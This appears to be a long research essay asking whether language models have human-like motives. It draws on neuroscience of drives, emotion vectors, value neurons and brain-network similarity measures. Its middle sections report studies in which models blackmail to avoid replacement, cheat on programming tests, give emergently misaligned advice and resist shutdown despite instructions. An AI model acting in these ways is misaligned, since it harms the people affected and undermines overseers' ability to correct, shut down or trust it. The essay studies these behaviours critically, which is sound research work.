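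This is a reasonable distinction, but it also applies to his own evidence. If a fall in visible cheating reveals little about hidden treachery, a rise also reveals little. That leaves the theoretical argument, which depends on how often treachery helps a model earn rewards in training.

Marks and colleagues agree that enough reinforcement learning could produce goals that do not belong to any persona. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on. But they did not find that the persona account became a worse guide to how assistants behave during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially. They describe this as an impression, and they themselves find the account useful.

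### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can test what models learn by imitation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers advised users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

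*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count.

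Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code, but with the user explaining that they needed it for a course on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The persona account would predict this, because someone who secretly puts flaws into a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, while someone who supplies them to a teacher is just being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

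Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment in several families of models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports all produced it. The paper also distinguishes emergent misalignment from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into complying with a harmful request, because the misaligned models can still refuse such requests.

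These results support Byrnes's view that models acquire human-like dispositions by imitation. The fine-tuning used no rewards, yet it changed how the models behaved on subjects that the examples did not mention. The results also show why it is risky to use people as a guide to how a model will change. A programmer who copied out 6,000 flawed programs for an employer would probably not begin to recommend crimes, because the copying would do little to change what the programmer wants. A model's new behaviour may resemble a malicious person's, but people do not seem to become malicious in this way.

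### Rival explanations of the effect

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the reason for such broad generalisation "remains contested". Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona already present in the model. Others emphasise the intention the examples imply, which fits easily with the persona account. A third group looks to the training process. Nadaf describes one such explanation, in which training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of what it changes also happens to control unrelated behaviour.

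Wang and colleagues found evidence of a persona inside GPT-4o. A feature they called the "toxic persona" became more active in misaligned versions of the model, and they could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

Nadaf looked for such a structure in a model with 14 billion weights before giving it any bad examples. The model processed the same reply twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once as careful. Since the words of the reply were identical, any difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the directions that made up this difference from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random set of directions of the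 same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that a representation of the speaker's character helps cause the effect, but it does not show where that representation came from. Nadaf began with a model that had already been through post-training, so pretraining on human text may not be the source. Removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which suggests that the procedure may have prevented it from portraying any bad character. When Nadaf fine-tuned models on the flawed code, those that saw it presented as teaching material gave misaligned answers more often than the others (4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%), which is the opposite of what the persona account predicts.

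Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about pretraining in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after fine-tuning from the pretrained model's activations on that question. We would expect this under the persona account, but also under any explanation in which fine-tuning builds on existing structure.

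The misaligned models also differ from one another. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had similarly observed that flawed code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice produces models that make harmful recommendations. A single malicious persona would not explain these differences. Several could, but anyone proposing this explanation would need to specify in advance which examples strengthen which persona.

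Domingues and colleagues also list studies in which reinforcement learning produced emergent misalignment after models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. Two accounts can explain this. In Byrnes's account, the reward favours whatever succeeds, including deceit. In the persona account of Marks and colleagues, a model that earns rewards by cheating becomes more like a person who cheats. The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens if developers tell the model during training that exploiting the flaws is acceptable. Permission should prevent most of the wider harm if the problem is what cheating implies about the assistant's character. It should help much less if the problem is that deceit succeeds, because success is still rewarded.

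## Drives, neuromodulation and bodily needs, and whether language models have counterparts

Groups of cells deep in the human brain respond to the state of the body and change what a person wants. A transformer starts training with nothing of the kind, though it can learn from human writing how hungry, frightened or devoted people behave. Because these cells help cause human motives, their absence from transformers is a better candidate for a critical disanalogy, in Bartha's sense, than sparse wiring or slow signals.

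### Hunger, aggression and parenting

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain in all vertebrates. Neuroscientists can switch groups of its cells on or off in mice and watch how behaviour changes. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes a group of cells that, when activated, makes mice attack females and even inanimate objects. Silencing the same cells stops attacks between males. Parenting depends on the nearby medial preoptic area.

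Hunger depends on cells called AgRP neurons, which make an animal eat. According to *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*, the peptide they release also dulls pain, inhibits sex hormones, and increases stress hormones and movement.

Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* that hunger can reverse how a mouse treats infants. Virgin female mice usually ignore pups or look after them, but after a few hours without food about 60% attacked them. They did not seem to mistake the pups for food, because their AgRP neurons, which quieten when a mouse detects food, became more active. The mice were not more aggressive in general either, since hunger did not make them more likely to attack adult intruders or prey. Thirty minutes of stimulating the fibres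 from AgRP neurons to the preoptic area also made every well-fed mouse in a small group attack pups.

The fibres release a chemical called neuropeptide Y, which makes preoptic neurons less active. Hormones affect how likely hungry mice are to attack, with 32% attacking at one stage of the reproductive cycle and 70% at another. When the researchers removed an oestrogen receptor from the preoptic area, all the hungry mice attacked, instead of the expected 40%.

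This is an example of neuromodulation, in which chemicals change the way many neurons respond and learn. The mice had learned nothing new about pups, but the same sight now led to the opposite behaviour. Neuromodulators can also control when an animal learns. An essay in Asterisk describes how dopamine neurons in a young songbird signal whether each note was closer to its tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the bird performs its song without correcting it.

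### Reward as the relief of a need

Hunger and thirst are homeostatic needs, which arise when a bodily variable leaves its set range. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used this idea to define reward. They describe the body's state, *H*, as a list of variables *hᵢ*, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point *hᵢ*\*. The animal's drive is a measure of its distance from all the set points:

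*D*(*H*) = (Σᵢ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The constants *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows as the body gets further from its set points. If an outcome changes the body's state by *K*, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose that *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, so that with a single variable the drive is the square of the deviation. A meal raises blood sugar by one unit. Its reward depends on the state of the animal that eats it:

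| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of sugar | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 unit short of sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At the set point | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 units short of sugar and 4 units short of water | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal, less rewarding to one that is also very thirsty, and mildly unpleasant to a full one.

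Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it values later rewards less than sooner ones. Without this discounting, the total reward would depend only on the body's starting and final states. An animal 3 units short of sugar could eat at once and recover fully, for a reward of 9. It could also starve until it was 5 units short, for a reward of −16, and then recover fully, for a reward of 25, which again totals 9. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, starving first is worth only −16 + 0.9 × 25 = 6.5, so the animal eats at once.

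Animals also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment that the model reproduces, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had prepared for the usual drop.

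Nothing comparable happens when developers train a language model on verifiable rewards. A correct proof earns the same score however many the model has already produced, and producing one doesn't relieve any shortage in the model. This difference comes from how developers train language models, not from a limit on artificial systems in general. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the homeostatic definition of reward to artificial agents.

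### Byrnes's steering subsystem

Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem, which makes up the rest, contains responses that evolution specified in advance. It can act by itself, as when a mouse's brainstem detects a dark shape expanding overhead and makes the mouse run. It also directs what the learning subsystem learns. On this view, squirrels and people have roughly similar cortex, but squirrels find it rewarding to bury nuts and people to gain the respect of others.

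The steering subsystem does not represent concepts such as colleagues or debts, so Byrnes has to explain how such things can motivate people. He proposes that some circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Asterisk illustrates this with laughter. Tickling, which combines a slight sense of danger with safety, makes babies laugh. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this reaction will gradually draw on more abstract signs of harmless danger, until an adult laughs at a joke about an awkward dinner party.

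Byrnes concludes that all human desires trace back to innate rewards. If someone keeps asking why you want something, he argues, the answers must eventually reach something you find good or bad in itself. He also points to intelligent people with sociopathy, who can correctly answer questions about what honour requires without being motivated by it. A person can therefore understand ethics without wanting to be ethical, and Byrnes attributes the presence or absence of that desire to innate social drives.

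Some anatomical evidence fits this picture. A 2023 study cited in Asterisk found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. But these regions also control breathing and temperature, so their variety does not show that they are the source of every desire. The experiments on hungry mice are more direct evidence that hypothalamic cells can change how an animal treats others. However, they concern an immediate response, while Byrnes's claim also covers desires that take years to develop, such as a wish for justice. The Asterisk essay largely agrees with Byrnes but describes his theory as far from validated in its details.

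If Byrnes is right about people, a language model that has only been pretrained resembles a learning subsystem with no steering subsystem. It may have learned what people have written about hunger and honour, but on this view nothing makes any outcome matter to it. Chemero reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that language models don't have living bodies.

"Matter" can mean that an outcome feels good or bad to the system, or that something inside the system makes it work harder or take greater risks for some outcomes than for others. The second meaning is enough for alignment, and researchers can test for it. They have looked inside language models for counterparts of both emotion and reward.

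### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed study of emotion in language models is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, all at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "vindictive". In each story, a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.

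For example, to get the vector for "desperate", they averaged the activations over all stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a direction that distinguishes desperation from other emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors responded to the meaning of new text. The "afraid" vector became more active as a user claimed to have taken increasingly dangerous doses of a painkiller, even though only the number in the text changed. Emotions that people judge to be similar also tended to have similar vectors. The main dimension along which the vectors varied had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because a much simpler analysis of emotion words might give a similar result.

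They next tested whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose one from every possible pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

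A correlation cannot show that the vectors cause the preferences, so the researchers used activation steering (unrelated to Byrnes's steering subsystem). They added a vector to the model's activations while it processed the names of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time against some alternative, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. The vectors affect preferences, but it is less clear how. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processes "format data into tables" might strengthen its preference for formatting data, or might make it represent a more pleasant activity.

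### Desperation and blackmail

The blackmail test is closer to a real decision. Claude played Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learned that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released version too often recognised the situation as a test.

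| Change to the model's activations | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

The added vectors were only a twentieth of the average size of the model's activations, compared with half in the preference test. The effects depended on the specific emotion, not simply on whether it was pleasant. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a little anger made it more common, but adding a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage.

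The "desperate" vector also affected how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the vector and about 70% when they strongly increased it. Its written reasoning sometimes remained composed while it cheated.

These results are evidence against the view that a model's emotional language is only decoration. They also support applying human psychology to models, because someone who knew how desperate people behave could have predicted the direction of the effects. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, calls such comparisons with humans "essential" for understanding these models' behaviour.

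Sofroniew and colleagues did not find evidence that Claude has a lasting emotional state of its own. The emotion vectors tracked whatever emotion was most relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors also worked the same way for Claude, the user and characters in a story. The researchers trained a classifier to detect what a speaker felt even when the speaker was hiding it. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

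A transformer may not need a lasting emotional state, because attention can retrieve earlier signs of an emotion whenever they become relevant. The mouse brain seems to use one. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* attributes aggression to a pattern of neural activity that can hold steady at many levels, so a mouse can stay at a given level of aggression for some time.

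Claude's token budget is the closest thing to a bodily need in the study, since it can run out as blood sugar can. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. But a body detects low blood sugar whether or not anyone mentions it, whereas Claude was responding to a number in its text. If that number had been false, we would expect the vector's activity to depend on the stated number rather than the true one.

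### What would count as an emotion?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words and are not emotions. They think an emotion must both interpret a situation in light of its context and reorganise how the whole system processes information in response. A frightened person, for example, attends to the threat, decides faster and prepares to flee. Goldenberg and Gross do not object that Claude lacks a face, a racing heart or conscious feelings.

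They accept that Claude partly meets the first condition, because its vectors respond flexibly to context, but they are troubled that each emotion has one consistent vector. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no brain region consistently and specifically active for any one emotion, and later work suggests that patterns of activity vary between people and occasions.

This is not a strong reason to deny that the vectors work like emotions. The researchers averaged over 1,200 stories to get each vector, which would hide any variation between the stories. Brain imaging also averages over many thousands of neurons, so it could easily miss small groups of cells like those that make mice attack.

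The second condition is harder for Claude to meet. Goldenberg and Gross say that the vectors change what Claude writes, as any other feature of the context would, but do not narrow its attention, speed up its decisions or shift its motivation. The model performs the same sequence of operations for every token, whatever emotion is active.

Some of this is inferred from the model's design, because the study measured Claude's outputs and not these aspects of its processing. Although the sequence of operations is fixed, attention weights depend on the current activations, so adding a "desperate" vector could make later layers attend more to the threat. The amount of text the model generates before acting also varies, and if the vector shortened it, the model would in effect be deciding faster. Researchers could measure both the attention weights and the number of tokens generated before the model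 acts.

Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model has emotions if its emotion-like representations caused lasting, interpretable changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of its responses. The changes would have to affect several parts of the system, not just the probability of the next token. They add that the system need not be biological, since a crowd facing a threat can show the same pattern without a single body.

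The blackmail results satisfy one item on this list, because adding the "desperate" vector changed both what the model did and how often. But the researchers applied the vector throughout the test. To meet the whole standard, a model would have to enter such a state in response to events and stay in it after the text was no longer about those events.

### Neurons that track success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a counterpart of the brain's reward system. They gave models mathematical problems and other tasks, and counted a correct final answer as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0. The value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that the model's final answer will be correct.

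The researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to estimate this value from the model's activations at one layer, using temporal difference learning. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The probe worked almost as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs, and the researchers named the units that supplied them value neurons. The probe could make an estimate before the model began its answer. Given one problem that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the probe gave the first a higher value 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

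They found "dopamine neurons" in a similar way. They had the model finish the same answer many times, starting either just before or just after a given paragraph, and took the change in its success rate as a prediction error. If a paragraph raised the success rate from 30% to 80%, the error would be 0.5. A small group of units was enough to predict these errors. One unit's activity rose sharply when the model found a crucial step and fell when it made a logical mistake.

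To test whether value neurons matter to the model, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the units in a single layer to zero. The model normally solved 75.2% of a set of mathematical problems. It solved 74.6% when the silenced units were chosen at random, but only 20.3%, averaged over four layers, when they were the top value neurons. Silencing value neurons in one layer also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on recalling facts. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the chosen units overlap with some that have unusually large activations. Removing those might damage the model regardless of what they represent.

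Even if later work confirms the result, a model could predict success without wanting it, just as a spectator can judge which team will win without caring. The loss of accuracy does not show that the model wants to succeed, because a model could fail after losing either its motivation or its ability to notice that an argument is going wrong. In another experiment, the researchers used the dopamine neurons to pick the best of several possible next steps. This raised average accuracy to 72.3%, from 66.1% when a program picked at random. But the researchers' program made the choice, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the signal to choose for itself.

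The homeostatic model suggests how to distinguish prediction from wanting. A hungry animal and a full one can both predict that a meal will raise blood sugar by one unit, but only the hungry one will work for it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to explain how the brain might adjust learned values to bodily needs in this way. Xu and colleagues did not look for anything in a language model that changes how much a correct answer is worth to it without changing its predictions. Finding this would be much better evidence of wanting than value neurons are.

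### Do models try to preserve themselves?

Some language models resist being shut down in tests, which we might not expect if they have no bodily needs. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 leading models in simulated emergencies, such as the threat of being replaced, and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail.

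Also in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of questions and told them that a shutdown would interrupt the work. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered the later questions. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), resistance reached 97% in one case despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested in a July 2025 post that the models may have resisted shutdown because they were trying to finish their work and had received conflicting instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Grok 4, a model from xAI, still resisted 67% of the time when Schlatter and colleagues clarified that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The figure fell to 2% when they added that this took priority over any other instruction. The paper also argues that most of the results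 for the other twelve models count against widespread resistance.

We would not expect a need to be this sensitive to wording. A starving animal, for example, keeps looking for food whatever it is told. But 67% is high for a model that has been told what to do if the two instructions conflict, so ambiguity may not be the whole explanation. Training on verifiable rewards could also have given the model a strong tendency to complete tasks, which would be dangerous but would not be a desire to survive.

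Another explanation, the persona account, is that the model is playing a character from many stories, the AI that fights back when it faces replacement. The emotion-vector study fits this explanation reasonably well. When the researchers strengthened the desperation vector, Claude wrote that blackmail was its only chance to survive. The same vector also made Claude cheat on programming tasks in which nothing threatened it, so it seems to produce what a desperate character would do in the circumstances rather than a specific concern for survival.

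Some newer tests try to avoid dramatic scenarios. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to decide whether new software should replace old software. It sometimes tells the model that it is the old system and sometimes that it is the new one. If the model exaggerates the drawbacks of switching only when it would be replaced, its judgement depends on its role. This is better evidence of bias than a threat of blackmail, but a model could also favour its assigned role because a person in that role would argue that way. Potter and colleagues (2026) have also studied cases in which models act to preserve a different model, which a desire for one's own survival would not explain.

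*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two of the main studies, including the one by Lynch and colleagues, and judges self-preservation "weakly plausible". Its main concern is that the scenarios were leading. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, models could protect their goals only by doing something harmful, and they sometimes justified the harm by their value to the company rather than by any wish to continue existing.

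The review also notes that both studies tested only reactions to an immediate threat. Animals that must maintain a bodily state also act before it is disturbed, as the ones that warmed up before their daily injection did. A model with a comparable drive should sometimes prepare for a shutdown that nobody has announced, for example by hiding its abilities or acquiring resources during unrelated work. Neither study looked for such preparation.

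## What similarity between brain activity and network activity shows

Researchers can also give brains and networks the same text or pictures and compare their internal activity. A close match would seem to weaken the objection, because it would mean that a transformer can reach much the same internal states as a brain despite its different architecture and learning rule. Many studies report such matches, but their relevance to motivation depends on how researchers measure a match and which parts of the brain they record.

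### Predicting brain activity from a network

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner records one value for each small block of tissue, or voxel, every second or two. An encoding model predicts these values from a network's activations. When people listen to a story in the scanner, researchers proceed roughly as follows:

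1. They run the story through a language model and save the activations at one layer. They average these over the words that the listener heard around the time of each scan, allowing for the delay in the blood's response. Each scan *t* now has a list of numbers, *xₜ*.
2. They use part of the story to find weights β that predict a voxel's activity, *yₜ*, from *xₜ*.
3. They use the same weights to predict the voxel's activity during the rest of the story, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.
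4. They divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach with such noisy data. One way to estimate the ceiling is to test how well other people's recordings predict this person's.

The usual method for step 2 is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σₜ (*yₜ* − *xₜ*·β)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression on hundreds or thousands of activations could fit the noise in the first part of the story and then predict the rest badly.

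Suppose that the correlation in step 3 is 0.32 and the noise ceiling is 0.40. The brain score is then 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. The share of variance that a prediction explains is the square of its correlation, so the network explains only about 10% of the variation in the voxel's recorded activity, and the best possible model would explain 16%. The score is high because it measures the network against the best possible model rather than against all the variation in the recording.

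The regression can combine a network's activations in any proportions, and it fits those proportions separately for each voxel. A high score means that the network contains information that varies with the voxel's activity. A network can get a high score without having any part that works the way that piece of brain does.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis doesn't require fitted weights. Researchers record the response of each system to a set of items, calculate how different the responses to each pair of items are, and put these distances in a matrix. They then compare the two matrices. With four pictures, each matrix contains six distinct distances, for which we can invent some values:

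| Pair of pictures | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cat and bus | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dog and car | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Dog and bus | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Car and bus | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both systems respond similarly to the two animals and similarly to the two vehicles. The correlation between the columns is 0.95, although nobody has matched any voxel with any unit in the network. Swapping the network's responses to the dog and the car would change the correlation to −0.57.

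Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is another measure of how similarly two systems arrange the same items. It equals 1 when the arrangements are identical.

### The case for convergence

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. On some of the recordings, the best model, a version of GPT-2, predicted nearly all the variance not attributed to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the human language system is built for prediction.

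Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, whatever their architecture or training data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are likewise partial records of the same scene, so a good vision model and a good language model should represent that scene similarly. The researchers tested this by checking how often a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model corresponded to its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

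Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, made a similar comparison with brains. They used scans of four people looking at photographs, and gave captions of the same photographs to 36 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They measured CKA between each model and 180 areas of the cortex, then averaged the nine highest scores (the top 5%). This average had a correlation of 0.89 with the models' performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. For 594 vision models, the correlation between alignment with the brain and accuracy at recognising images was 0.53.

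The correlation of 0.89 means that models with better test results also tended to have higher alignment with brain activity. It does not measure how high that alignment was or show that language models are 89% brain-like. Larger models usually do better on such tests, so anything else that changes with size could contribute to the correlation. Many of the 36 models also belong to a few families, such as Llama and Qwen, whose members share much of their design and training data, so the models do not provide 36 independent tests.

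The design supports Huh and colleagues in one respect, because the people saw photographs while the models read sentences. Any genuine match must therefore come from content that the photographs and sentences share, such as a dog running on a beach.

Shen and colleagues also followed several small language models through training. Alignment with brain activity began to rise after about 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%, when performance on two tests had only reached about half its final level. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because alignment could rise first without being necessary for the later gains. A model may learn early which words have similar meanings, and this may be enough to produce most of the alignment, while the tests also require abilities that take longer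 to learn.

### Timing and word meaning

Critics have looked for simpler explanations of high brain scores. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Activity in an fMRI scan changes slowly, so moments close together look alike. Earlier researchers had often split these moments at random between fitting and test data, which made it possible to predict a test moment from its neighbours in the fitting data without capturing anything about language. With such random splits, features that encoded only which moments were close together predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 did.

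When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring moments together, sentence length and position in the passage explained the scores of untrained networks. For one of the fMRI datasets, these two features and the meanings of individual words explained most of what a trained GPT-2 could predict. A follow-up by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) reported that position and the rate at which words appeared predicted the recordings about as well as trained models did.

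*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. It avoided the problem with random splits by holding out a whole ten-minute run at a time. It compared BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, with FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. FastText represents "bank" the same way whether the sentence is about money or a river, while BERT takes the rest of the sentence into account.

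BERT predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages, but FastText did as well or better on average across the brain. Most pairs of BERT's layers had similar scores in most areas, even though the activations themselves changed considerably from layer to layer. The layers also didn't show the pattern one might expect if BERT and the brain processed language in similar stages, with early layers matching areas that process sound and later layers matching areas that process meaning. Yang and colleagues think much of the match comes from word meanings that every layer preserves.

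Context did add some explanatory power. When the researchers combined BERT's last layer with the fixed word vectors at its input, the last layer explained unique variance in 46 of 416 areas, and the input vectors did so in none. The study may also underestimate the value of context, because BERT received only the current sentence, which averaged 15 words, and the story was simple. The correlations were also tiny, which is another reason for caution. Even in the best-predicted of the large cortical networks, the average did not exceed 0.038, which corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variance.

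Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, gave language models much more context, up to 640 words. Using scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, they calculated which words contributed most to predicting brain activity and which contributed most to predicting the next word. The two sets overlapped little, though more than chance would produce. Predicting the next word depended more on grammar, and especially on words at the start and end of the passage, while predicting brain activity depended more on meaning and on the story's events and characters. This fits the idea that brains and language models match because both represent what the text is about, and makes it less likely that they match mainly because both predict the next word.

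### Removing the brain from the comparison

One way to test what a similarity score measures is to destroy the correspondence between the brain data and the network's activity and see how far the score falls. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, did this with three small language models from the Pythia family. He fine-tuned them on 627 sentences for which brain scans of volunteers already existed. He trained each model to predict the next token and also to arrange the sentences in one of its layers as closely as possible to their arrangement in the brain activity.

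For comparison, Rahbar trained other copies on shuffled scans, in which each sentence came with the brain's response to a different sentence, or on random noise. He then scored every copy against the real scans. The results for the smallest model were as follows:

| What the model learned to match | CKA with the real scans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| The real scans | 0.34 |
| Shuffled scans | 0.31 |
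| Random noise | 0.31 |

A model trained on scans of the wrong sentences improved almost as much as one trained on the correct scans, so the first two rows alone are not enough to show that training made the model much more brain-like. Across the three models, the shuffled and random targets recovered between 83% and 92% of the score.

Part of the reason is that CKA can be well above zero for unrelated data. Rahbar summarised the scans in 128 dimensions. When he compared the real scans with the shuffled ones, without any model, CKA was 0.20, which is about 128 dimensions divided by 627 sentences. With 256 dimensions it was 0.41. CKA was close to this ratio in all four cases he tried, so researchers can estimate the baseline before they train anything.

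The real scans still had a small advantage of 0.03 to 0.07, which was statistically reliable in all three models, so the models did learn something specific to the brain, but it did not detectably improve their grammar. The range of 83% to 92% applies to models that Rahbar trained to match brain data and scored on the same sentences, so it does not mean that 83% to 92% of an ordinary brain score is spurious. But Shen and colleagues also used a form of CKA. They checked that their results were consistent across people and settings of the measure, and a spurious baseline could pass both checks. The correlation of 0.89 would be more convincing if it disappeared when each photograph had the wrong caption.

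### Whether scores can tell models apart

A high similarity score does not show that a network works like a brain if networks that work differently score just as high. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested 47 vision models against brain scans of ten people watching more than a thousand three-second videos. For most visual areas, several models with different designs and training were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. With encoding models, the top networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This did not happen with representational similarity analysis.

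Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. Activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, might closely match activity in V1 and its neighbour V2 in another person, but only weakly match activity in an area that responds to faces. They found that each area of the visual cortex has a characteristic pattern of strong and weak matches, which is much the same from person to person. A network that truly resembles V1 should reproduce this whole pattern as well as predict V1's activity.

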